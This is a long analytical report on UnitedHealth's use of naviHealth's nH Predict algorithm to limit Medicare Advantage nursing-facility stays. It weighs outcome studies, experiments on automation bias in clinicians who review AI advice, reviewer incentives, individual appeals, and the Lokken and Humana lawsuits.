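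The researchers suggest that moving patients to cheaper settings may have caused the extra deaths. The geographical pattern supports this explanation, but the implied effect seems large for a change of facility. If every extra death after a hip fracture was among the 14.4 percent of patients who missed rehabilitation, their risk of dying within 90 days would have had to rise by about 9 percentage points, when the usual risk was about 11 percent. Other features of private plans, or differences in health that the researchers couldn't measure, may account for some of the extra deaths.

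An earlier comparison summarised by HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, also found fewer readmissions among private plan members but slightly more deaths within 90 days of strokes and joint replacements. Readmissions are therefore a poor measure of health, partly because they don't include patients who die at home without returning to hospital.

None of this evidence directly links nH Predict to patient harm. The 2026 study covers a period before UnitedHealth's plans began using naviHealth, and it concerns rehabilitation facilities, for which UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool.

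### How an average can hide the sickest patients

The reassuring and worrying results can both be right. Suppose 1,000 patients leave their nursing facilities a few days sooner. Most benefit slightly, perhaps because they avoid infections, while the 100 sickest do much worse. These figures are invented:

| Patients | Readmitted after longer stays | Readmitted after shorter stays |
|---|---|---|
| 900 less sick | 207 (23%) | 189 (21%) |
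| 100 sickest | 40 (40%) | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 247 (24.7%) | 239 (23.9%) |

The overall rate falls even though the risk to the sickest patients rises by 10 points. A study that left out most of those 100 people would make the shorter stays look even better.

There is evidence that an extra day of care helps some patients more than others. Where private plans are common, facilities tend to shorten stays for traditional Medicare patients as well. *The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023) used this pattern to estimate the effect of an extra day on patients whose own coverage had not changed. On average, the extra day reduced readmissions only slightly, and the savings did not cover its cost. The benefit was greatest for the most complex patients, those with the longest predicted stays. These patients would also lose the most days if a plan held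 everyone to an average stay.

Private plans may also treat very sick patients differently from the start. Roy and colleagues found that plan members in general were no less likely to enter a nursing facility. But *Medicare-Covered Services Near the End of Life* found that, among hospital patients in their last six months of life, private plan members were about 5 percentage points less likely to go on to a rehabilitation or nursing facility and slightly more likely to go home with no care. Some may have preferred to be at home.

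The evidence on everyday function is mixed. *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes* (Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2024) compared about 285,000 home care patients and found that private plan members received fewer visits and were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care. Roy and colleagues, however, found slightly more improvement among private plan members at home. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) used patients' own accounts and found that fewer private plan members reported improving during their care. Becker's Payer Issues noted that this difference was no longer statistically significant at the end of care.

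### Waiting for approval

Waiting for an insurer's decision can also harm patients. *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), a systematic review, gathered 25 studies that linked prior authorization to worsening disease, avoidable hospital stays and lower rates of disease-free survival. Because the review set out to collect evidence of harm, it can't show how often prior authorization is harmless or prevents bad treatment. The researchers also acknowledged that a small number of retrospective studies could not measure the total harm.

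Little of the review seems to apply to nursing facilities. Eleven of the studies concerned psychiatric illness or addiction, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Call for 'Radical Collaboration'* (2026), and others dealt with cancer, heart disease and children's medicine. A patient who misses psychiatric medication faces different risks from one who waits in a hospital bed for a place in a nursing facility.

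The best evidence on patients waiting for post-acute care comes from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that Medicare Advantage members spent two to nine days longer in hospital before moving to post-acute care than patients with traditional Medicare, as LeadingAge reported. A coalition that includes hospital associations commissioned the work, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage members have longer hospital stays than those with traditional Medicare*. NORC did not test whether prior authorization caused the delay, and a shortage of nursing facility beds might also keep patients waiting.

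The extra hospital days bear on the insurers' defence because Roy and colleagues started counting when patients left hospital. If a plan member waited two more days for a bed and then spent 6.3 fewer days in the facility, she spent only 4.3 fewer days away from home. The results also exclude patients who died while waiting.

In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 26 percent said that prior authorization had led to a serious harm, such as a hospital stay, lasting disability or death, for a patient in their care (ACOI's *Prior Authorization Burden Remains High Despite Insurer Promises* (2026)). The figure is a poor measure of how many patients are harmed, because each doctor judged whether prior authorization was the cause and a single case was enough for a yes. The association also campaigns against prior authorization requirements.

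### Patients who challenged their discharge

*Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (Deardorff, Tominaga and colleagues, 2026) examined 47 patients who appealed their discharge from one California nursing facility. Eleven won, and 36 lost their final appeal. Studies of whole plans, by contrast, include many people who were happy to leave.

Ten of those who lost were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with none of those who won. But two of those who won died within 30 days, and none of those who lost did. There were too few patients for either result to support a conclusion. If winning had no connection with later health, all ten hospital stays would fall among those who lost about one time in 20 by chance, and both deaths would fall among those who won about as often. Those who won were also eight years older on average.

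Pressure from insurers also may not explain all the appeals in the study, because 20 of the 47 patients had traditional Medicare, where the facility usually sets the discharge date. Staff had recorded their own medical concerns about the discharge in only four cases, though their notes on appeals were sparse. Many of the patients may have needed help with meals and housework, which Medicare's post-acute benefit doesn't cover.

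This facility may be unusual. The outside reviewer Acentra sided with the patient in 48 percent of cases where a Medicare Advantage plan had ended coverage, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026).

### What naviHealth measured

The only before-and-after figures on nH Predict seem to come from naviHealth. *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, 2019), a company paper, described a large health plan in the Northeast whose average nursing facility stay fell from a high of 18.7 days to a low of 14.1 between 2014 and 2019. Readmissions fell by 3 percent, more patients went home, and their function at discharge held steady. The paper had no comparison group and did not report deaths. Weekly therapy rose from 546 to 630 minutes, but if those figures match the longest and shortest average stays, the average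 patient received about 13 percent less therapy in total.

According to the paper, naviHealth set its targets by comparing each patient with similar ones from the "top performing" nursing facilities, which it chose partly for efficiency. A target based on those records could be shorter than the average stay of similar patients across all facilities. The paper calls the projected days and therapy hours "utilization targets", a term that is hard to reconcile with a tool that only informs planning. It also warns that 14.1 days would not suit every patient.

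### A study that could isolate the algorithm

Outside researchers can see when a stay ended and whether the patient later died or returned to hospital, but not the date nH Predict projected or whether anyone at the plan used it. Roy and colleagues even lacked details on each patient's type of plan. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of everything a private plan does, including its choice of facilities, its copayments and its denials.

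A randomised trial would be the most direct test. naviHealth could hide the projection from its staff for a random half of its patients and otherwise handle every case the same way. The trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in 90-day deaths from 11 to 12 percent. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare approved enough nursing facility admissions to fill both groups in about two months.

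With access to the company's records, researchers could also check whether coverage tends to stop on the projected date. If terminations jumped on that day, with no such jump among similar patients in traditional Medicare, the projection would probably be influencing payment. Measuring harm would take more care. Patients who leave just after the date may do worse than those who leave just before it simply because they were recovering more slowly.

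To test whether the tool harmed patients, researchers would need projections that differed for reasons unrelated to health. For example, if naviHealth updated its database between May and June, one woman might receive a projected stay of 15 days in May, and another with the same injury and scores might receive 19 days in June. If patients with the shorter projections lost coverage sooner and then died or returned to hospital more often, the tool would be the likely cause.

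Comparing plans before and after they hired naviHealth would be easier, but it wouldn't isolate the software's effect, because those plans also got naviHealth's coordinators, physicians and admission rules. For admissions, the timing of two later changes helps separate the software from the rest. naviHealth stopped running nH Predict on nursing facility requests in May 2023 but did not loosen its rules for frontline staff until November. A change in denials during those six months, compared with the change at insurers that didn't use naviHealth, would suggest what the tool had contributed, unless the company had quietly changed something else after the first STAT article.

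Any of these studies should report results for the sickest patients separately and follow them for at least six months. Researchers should also ask relatives how much care they had to provide.

### Harm to health, finances and rights

A patient can lose money or a legal right without any lasting damage to her health. Patients at the California facility who won their appeals stayed about four days longer after appealing than those who lost, with little further improvement in function. At traditional Medicare's average rate, four days cost about $2,700. A patient who had to pay that herself would be poorer even if she recovered fully. If she still met Medicare's criteria, her plan would also have withheld a benefit she was entitled to.

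The evidence of harm to health is less certain. Most patients can probably leave a nursing facility somewhat earlier without measurable harm, but the sickest probably benefit from more time. There are also serious signs that private plans' limits on rehabilitation led to the deaths of some stroke and hip fracture patients. Nobody has yet shown how much nH Predict added to any of these harms.

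## Experiments on people who review a machine's advice

Insurers say that a physician makes every denial, which protects patients from bad software. This works only if the physician notices and corrects the software's errors. Researchers have tested how well clinicians notice such errors by deliberately giving them bad advice. They often find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

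### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggested diagnoses, but the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 85 percent for their reasoning and doctors with flawed advice scored 73 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the three with flawed advice by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors did so, according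 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would learn from experience that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels meant nothing, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but they still gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56 percent of those labelled less sensitive.

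In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. The physicians again gave it more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and on average rated it moderately effective for both groups.

These physicians knew nothing about their patients except the label, so it was reasonable to trust the label at first. A medical reviewer at an insurer can compare the software's estimate with the patient's records. But the physicians in the experiment learned every patient's outcome, while naviHealth's staff said they did not always learn how patients fared after discharge.

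### Whether experience, explanations or time help

The Pakistani trial shows that training did not prevent automation bias. It can't show whether training reduced it, because every participant had been trained.

Experience somewhat protects reviewers from a machine's wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

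*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they were also shown a visual explanation.

Bad advice can be more persuasive when a cited source seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then look at an AI's answer with its cited sources and decide whether to change their own. The AI raised their overall accuracy from 71 to 83 percent. But when the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported the AI's answer gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support.

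These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have found a source convincing because they already liked the answer. Still, nH Predict's report also includes apparent support, a comparison with similar patients, which a reviewer could easily take as evidence about the patient whose claim is under review.

There is less evidence on time pressure. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations on 21 cases. One group had 45 seconds per case and the other had no limit, but the groups saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the deadline. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they earned points for rejecting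 them and learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

Even 45 seconds is generous beside the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per claim.

### Good advice that people ignored

Clinicians sometimes reject a machine's correct advice. In the same study, participants rejected 16 percent of the correct recommendations. Physicians in Chanda's study kept a wrong answer in 36 percent of the cases where the AI offered the right one. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 percent of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it.

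Pathologists in a randomised trial did better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that adopting the wrong prediction made the pathologists less accurate in 12 of those 120. The pathologists could see images of the tissue itself, which may have made the AI's errors easier to spot.

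Overriding a machine's advice can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. But *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers who had an algorithm's help made decisions with smaller racial and economic disparities than following the algorithm alone would have produced.

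The experiments show that a reviewer's presence is weak evidence that she would have caught a mistake, but they don't support a general claim that human review is worthless.

### Doctors who decide coverage

There seems to be no controlled experiment on the physicians who sign US health insurers' denials. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) compares the outputs of one company's software with nurses' decisions, but doesn't measure how the software changes what nurses decide.

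The closest study comes from Chile, where a non-profit insurer pays for treatment and lost wages after accidents at work. Doctors at its clinics decide whether each injury is work-related and therefore covered. In November 2019, the insurer introduced a pop-up alert in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. When a doctor entered certain diagnoses, the alert warned that, judging by past decisions, the case was probably ineligible. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) found that the alert reduced approvals for those diagnoses by 3.9 percentage points, from about 35 percent.

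A committee at each clinic reviewed the doctors' decisions, and the alert also reduced the committee's reversals by 1.9 points. The researchers, one of whom had worked for the insurer, took this as a sign of better decisions. But the committee almost never reversed a refusal, so if the alert led a doctor to refuse a worker who deserved coverage, the committee would probably not have corrected the mistake. The two figures also suggest that the committee would have reversed only about half of the approvals that the alert eliminated, although it did not have time to review every case.

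Alé-Chilet and colleagues also tried to find out why the doctors changed their decisions. Doctors with longer service reacted more to the alert, as did those who had been approving the most cases. If the alert had mainly given doctors information, new doctors should have reacted most, because they knew least about the insurer's past decisions. The results suggest that some doctors simply preferred to comply, but those who had been approving the most cases may have had the most to learn about how far they differed from their colleagues.

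### Safeguards for reviewers

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to repeat its mistakes. Judging first helped mainly when the advice was wrong.

When a machine's advice is usually right, people who make their own judgment before seeing it may do worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared judging first with seeing the AI's opinion first among 70 clinicians, using a custom version of GPT-4 that was generally more accurate than they were. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

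Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is also only partial protection. Chanda's physicians wrote down their own answers first and still gave up about a third of their correct ones when the AI wrongly disagreed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays also answered first, and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by about 5 points, or nearly 10 among students.

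*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other safeguards, such as showing a range instead of a single number, keeping workloads manageable and checking a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine. It also recommends that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement needs an explanation, a busy reviewer can save time by agreeing. According to former naviHealth staff, managers wanted explanations when a stay ran past its projected date, so disagreeing with the projection meant extra work.

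An insurer could also test its reviewers as the laboratories do, by adding old cases with deliberately wrong projections to their queue and counting how many errors they catch.

### When disagreement has a price

Participants in the laboratory experiments faced no penalty for disagreeing with the machine. Choudhury's participants lost points only for being wrong. But former naviHealth coordinators described pressure to meet the 1 percent target and discipline for missing it. A coordinator in that position might follow a projection despite knowing it is wrong.

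McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the difference mathematically. In their model, a recommendation can change what people believe, but it can also make them reluctant to depart from it, for example because they fear an audit. Applied to a case where the software advises ending coverage, the model predicts that a reviewer will approve more care only if she thinks the chance that the patient needs it is at least

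(u + x) / (u + d + x)

Here u is the reviewer's loss from approving care the patient doesn't need, and d is her loss from denying care the patient does need. The extra penalty x applies if she approves unneeded care against the software's advice. If u and d are both 1 and x is 0, she approves whenever she is at least 50 percent sure that the patient needs the care. If x is 2 instead, she has to be at least 75 percent sure.

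Training the reviewer or having her judge the case first may give her a more accurate idea of whether the patient needs care. But she would still need to be 75 percent sure before approving the care.

A length-of-stay target could be harsher than this, because it counts every extra day, including days the patient plainly needs. Suppose the reviewer receives a fixed penalty each time she departs from the projection, even when she is right. With u and d still at 1, a penalty of 0.5 again means she has to be 75 percent sure that the patient needs care before she approves it. If the penalty is more than 1, she will deny care even when she is certain. No remedy for automation bias can help that patient, because the reviewer has already reached the right conclusion. The company would have to change the target or stop penalising staff for missing it.

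Evidence from the courts suggests that the consequences judges could face for a decision affect how they use recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, perhaps because it gave judges some protection from blame if the decision went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, which an ordinary habit of trusting the algorithm would not explain.

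At naviHealth, the two causes may affect different people. Coordinators had the length-of-stay target, so pressure could explain their recommendations. The public evidence doesn't show that the company rewarded medical reviewers for denials, so habit or haste is more likely in their case. A careful physician could still catch a bad referral, as long as the coordinator's notes described the patient fairly.

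### Records that would tell the causes apart

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject a system's recommendations as one measure of whether human oversight is real. An insurer could calculate this override rate for each coordinator and medical reviewer. A low rate alone is not good evidence of weak oversight, since a good tool needs few corrections, and the bail judges' decisions show that reviewers can override a tool often and badly. The pattern of overrides would be more informative than the rate, especially alongside other records.

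| Record | If staff defer out of habit | If managers enforce the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of overrides | Few in either direction | Few that lengthen a stay, more that shorten one |
| Timing of overrides | Steady | Fewer longer stays when a coordinator is over her target |
| Time per case | Often short | Possibly long, because the clinician studies the case and then gives way |
| Clinician's own notes | Agree with the projection | Sometimes support more care than the clinician recommended |
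| Discipline | Unrelated to overrides | More common after overrides that lengthen stays |

The comparisons would have to be between staff with similar patients, because a coordinator with sicker patients will have good reason to extend more stays.

UnitedHealth already has to produce evaluation and disciplinary records in the patients' lawsuit. But an investigator also needs the algorithm's projection for each patient to tell which decisions overrode it.

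A simple experiment could test more directly whether coordinators follow the projections out of habit or because they are under pressure to meet the target. naviHealth could give coordinators a sample of closed cases, with the projections attached, and ask how much care each patient needed, promising that managers would never see the answers. If the coordinators still followed the projections, habit would be the likely explanation. If they favoured longer stays than they had recommended at the time, pressure would be the leading explanation.

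## What judges have decided about the denials

Nobody can make naviHealth run that experiment, but a court can order the company to hand over its records and make its staff testify. This is happening in lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana, though neither case has reached trial. The judges who hear individual patients' Medicare appeals are the ones who have decided whether those patients should have received care.

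### Three patients who appealed

Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying on day 17, and she waited more than a year for a judge to rule in her favour. Ross and Herman reported that she had to use up her life savings and enrol in Medicaid in the meantime. She died in December 2022.

Dolores Millam got a ruling faster. nH Predict had projected 15 days for her broken leg, a period that ended around 18 August 2020. A couple of days later, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, UnitedHealthcare notified her that it had stopped paying for her nursing home. She could not put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist. Her daughter, Holly Hennessy, made about 100 phone calls and lost the first two appeals. She kept her mother in the home, and the bill grew to almost $40,000. On 25 November, about three months after the notice, a judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare had given no good reason to stop paying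 for a patient who was still "a safety risk". The insurer had to cover the whole stay.

Before the judge ruled that UnitedHealthcare owed the money, an independent reviewer, Livanta, had upheld the denial. It found that Millam had no "medical issues to support the need for daily skilled nursing care". Help with dressing or getting out of bed does not count as skilled care by itself, which may explain Livanta's view.

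naviHealth first told Gloria Bent that her husband Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery, would leave his nursing facility on 4 July 2022. The company dropped that date and issued its first denial on 23 July, about six weeks into his recovery. Bent appealed to Medicare's outside reviewer and quickly won, and did so again after a second denial. A third denial came a few days later, and she lost that appeal. Gary came home with a fever and pain in his head and neck, and by the next morning he did not recognise his wife. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis and died the following March, aged 82.

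Bent told her story under oath to the Senate subcommittee. naviHealth would not discuss it with the reporters unless she signed a privacy waiver. No judge heard her case, and the reviewer who decided the last appeal sided with the plan. The timing does not prove that the denial caused the meningitis or the patient's death, although nurses might have noticed the infection sooner than his family could. The case is also weak evidence that naviHealth enforces its first projected date, since it let him stay almost three weeks past that date.

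In Walter's and Millam's cases, judges found that two insurers had refused to pay for care they owed. The judges did not need to decide whether an algorithm was responsible, because a Medicare appeal decides only whether the patient qualified for coverage. Walter's file comes closest to showing that an algorithm was responsible, because it shows a naviHealth medical director citing the algorithm's estimate.

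Their families also had the time and money to keep appealing. Chris Comfort, chief operating officer of a Bronx hospital for dying patients, told Ross and Herman that an appeal can take up to two and a half years and outlast a patient who has three months to live.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Winning an appeal can get one patient's money back, but it doesn't change how the insurer treats anyone else. The families who filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023 want to represent UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members across the country.

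Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits that he entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, that somebody appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover the care he received after the denial. But it denies the central accusation, that it used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide how much care to cover. After the first major ruling, it publicly called the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

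UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued that the patients had sued too early, because none had finished Medicare's appeals process, and that federal law barred their claims, which all relied on state law. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but let the other two proceed.

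### Suing before the appeals are over

Medicare law normally requires a patient to take a dispute about benefits through every level of appeal before going to court. Judge Tunheim decided that this requirement applied. The patients said they were challenging how UnitedHealth made decisions, but he thought their complaint was still about refused care.

The judge then excused the patients from finishing the appeals process for two reasons. A payment that arrives years later can't repair the harm to someone who went without treatment. Also, if the complaint was accurate, nobody could finish the process. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end so that no court would see them. The company has since denied both allegations.

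Bent's three denials fit the first of those allegations. Millam's case does not fit the second very well, because UnitedHealthcare let it go to a ruling. The small number of patients who reach court also has an innocent explanation, since those who win an appeal have nothing left to sue over.

This part of the decision may be open to challenge. Courts also consider whether a lawsuit is separate from the dispute over benefits, and Tunheim found that this one was not. The federal appeals court for his region has never settled whether a patient must meet all three conditions or only some.

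### How federal law displaced most of the claims

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so judges can't apply a state law to a subject that Congress has taken over. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress took over most regulation of Medicare Advantage by providing that federal standards for these plans "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except state rules on licensing and on whether an insurer has enough money to pay its claims.

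Until 2003, Medicare's rules displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Congress then removed that condition, so they can now displace a state law even when it agrees with them. If a state requires insurers to use reasonable standards when they judge a claim, and Medicare has its own rules on how a plan must judge one, a Medicare Advantage member can't sue under the state law, even if her plan has broken both. The plan's conduct is still illegal, but she has to rely on Medicare's appeals and on the government to enforce its rules.

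Tunheim therefore dismissed each claim that would have required a judge to decide something Medicare already regulates.

| Claim | What a judge would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth did what its plan documents promised | Continues |
| Breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing | The same | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | Which care UnitedHealth should have paid for | Dismissed |
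| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California law | Whether UnitedHealth used reasonable standards to evaluate claims | Dismissed |

The two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, without mentioning artificial intelligence. A judge can decide whether the company kept that promise without applying any Medicare rule. When UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to reconsider, he refused but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

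The surviving case is narrower than most descriptions of it. The patients have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide. They don't have to show that they needed more care or that nH Predict was inaccurate, because replacing the physicians with even a perfectly accurate tool could break that promise. Proving that the tool was terrible would not be enough if everybody ignored it.

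Physicians signed the denials, which complicates the plaintiffs' case. The judge in the Cigna case rejected the idea that a doctor's signature on a computer's decision is enough, but he was interpreting Cigna's documents, and Tunheim doesn't have to follow him. UnitedHealth's promise also mentions clinical staff, which could include care coordinators. The company might argue that a coordinator who follows a projection to meet her target is still clinical staff making a decision.

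The good faith claim may help the patients, because the duty of good faith generally prevents a company from following the wording of a contract while depriving the other side of what it was supposed to get. The patients could argue that they were promised clinical judgment, and that a clinician who risks her job by disagreeing with the software can't provide it.

Contract law protects patients only as far as the insurer's own wording does. If UnitedHealth rewrote its plan documents to say that software takes part in coverage decisions, future members might have no contract claim over its use.

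### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

After a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand evidence from the other in a stage called discovery. In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse nursing facility care to the patients named in the suit. It planned to ask for judgment in its favour on those patients' claims before discovery went further.

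If a physician had signed every one of those denials, this would have let UnitedHealth try to end the case before the patients' lawyers saw how it set targets for coordinators or disciplined them. The court refused because the facts about the named patients were too hard to separate from the facts about everyone else.

The two sides kept arguing about how much UnitedHealth had to produce. In March 2026, Shannon Elkins, the magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered the company to turn over coordinators' evaluations and much more. The order, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply.

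| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its development goals, its expected benefits and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions; the names of the people who developed it | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on projected savings in post-acute care, and on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims | The overall value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
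| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical reviewers since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict and the names of the board's members; documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals |
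| Coverage terminations | Names and contact details of the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients | The names of thousands of others who made such decisions |

UnitedHealth wanted to exclude records from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed because the patients need those records to find out what changed. She wrote, for example, that the Senate report confirmed that UnitedHealth's post-acute denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool. The rate did more than double, but the Senate's figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase.

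The documents on projected savings could help distinguish between two of the rival explanations. They would support UnitedHealth's account if executives expected to save money by eliminating stays that clinicians considered unnecessary. If executives instead calculated the savings from shorter stays without asking who needed the care, they would seem more likely to have been working toward a savings target.

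The 300 terminations could be just as useful. The patients' lawyers can now approach staff who never volunteered to speak to reporters. But Elkins did not say how to choose the 300 patients, and the selection could be misleading if either side controlled it.

Her decision to protect the source code follows from the narrow contract claims, and it means the leading lawsuit over nH Predict may end without anyone testing the tool's accuracy.

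Elkins excluded rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals because a naviHealth executive had sworn that the company does not use the tool for them, and the patients' lawyers offered no contrary evidence. Her ruling settles what UnitedHealth has to produce, and the lawyers could still challenge the executive's account if they find such evidence.

### The argument over what members lost

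No court has yet allowed the named patients to represent other members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives their lawyers until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission. UnitedHealth can respond until 4 March 2027, and the patients' final reply is due a month later, so a decision is unlikely before spring. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken broke his leg.

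Several of the patients have died with the case still unresolved. Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull were suing in their own names in February 2025, but by August 2026 their estates had replaced them. Hull's executors asked to take his place in July 2026, in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026). Of the eight remaining plaintiffs, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner are still suing on their own behalf.

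Meanwhile, the two sides are arguing about money. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say that one way to measure members' loss is by how much they overpaid for their insurance. Suppose a woman pays $40 a month for a plan because she expects clinicians to decide on her care, but would have paid only $30 had she known about nH Predict. By that measure, she has lost $120 a year, even if the plan has never refused her anything.

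This approach would make it easier to treat members as a group, because nobody would have to examine each person's medical records. But it fits badly with how people pay for Medicare Advantage. Many members pay no premium, as UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) notes, because the government provides most of the money.

In March 2026, the patients' lawyers asked for every bid that UnitedHealth had sent to Medicare since 2017. According to the company, they said its misstatements in these bids had led Medicare to approve rates that were too high. UnitedHealth calls this theory baseless and unrelated to the contract claims. UnitedHealth also asked to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge a price a regulator has approved.

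The lawyers replied that they had described the overpayment theory from the start and that UnitedHealth had waited too long. They also cited an earlier insurance case in which Tunheim held that the doctrine did not apply, because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. So what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict could matter. The company filed an amended answer on 4 September, which suggests it got permission to add the defence.

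For a family like Lokken's, a partial refund of premiums would cover very little of what they spent on nearly a year of care. As an alternative, the lawyers have asked for compensation for the broken promises. That could be worth much more to the patients who lost coverage, but the amount would vary by patient, which gives UnitedHealth an argument against treating them as a group.

When UnitedHealth asked for the new defence on 10 August, neither side had yet questioned a witness about the facts under oath.

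### The lawsuit against Humana

Humana hired naviHealth too, and Humana members filed a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in Kentucky in 2023. One of them, Sharon Merkley, alleges that she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, even though she kept winning her appeals. She alleges that she received five more after another hospital stay. According to the complaint, Humana had no new facts to justify any of these denials.

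Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). It says it did not use nH Predict to deny coverage, and that a physician assessed each patient individually and applied only Medicare's criteria.

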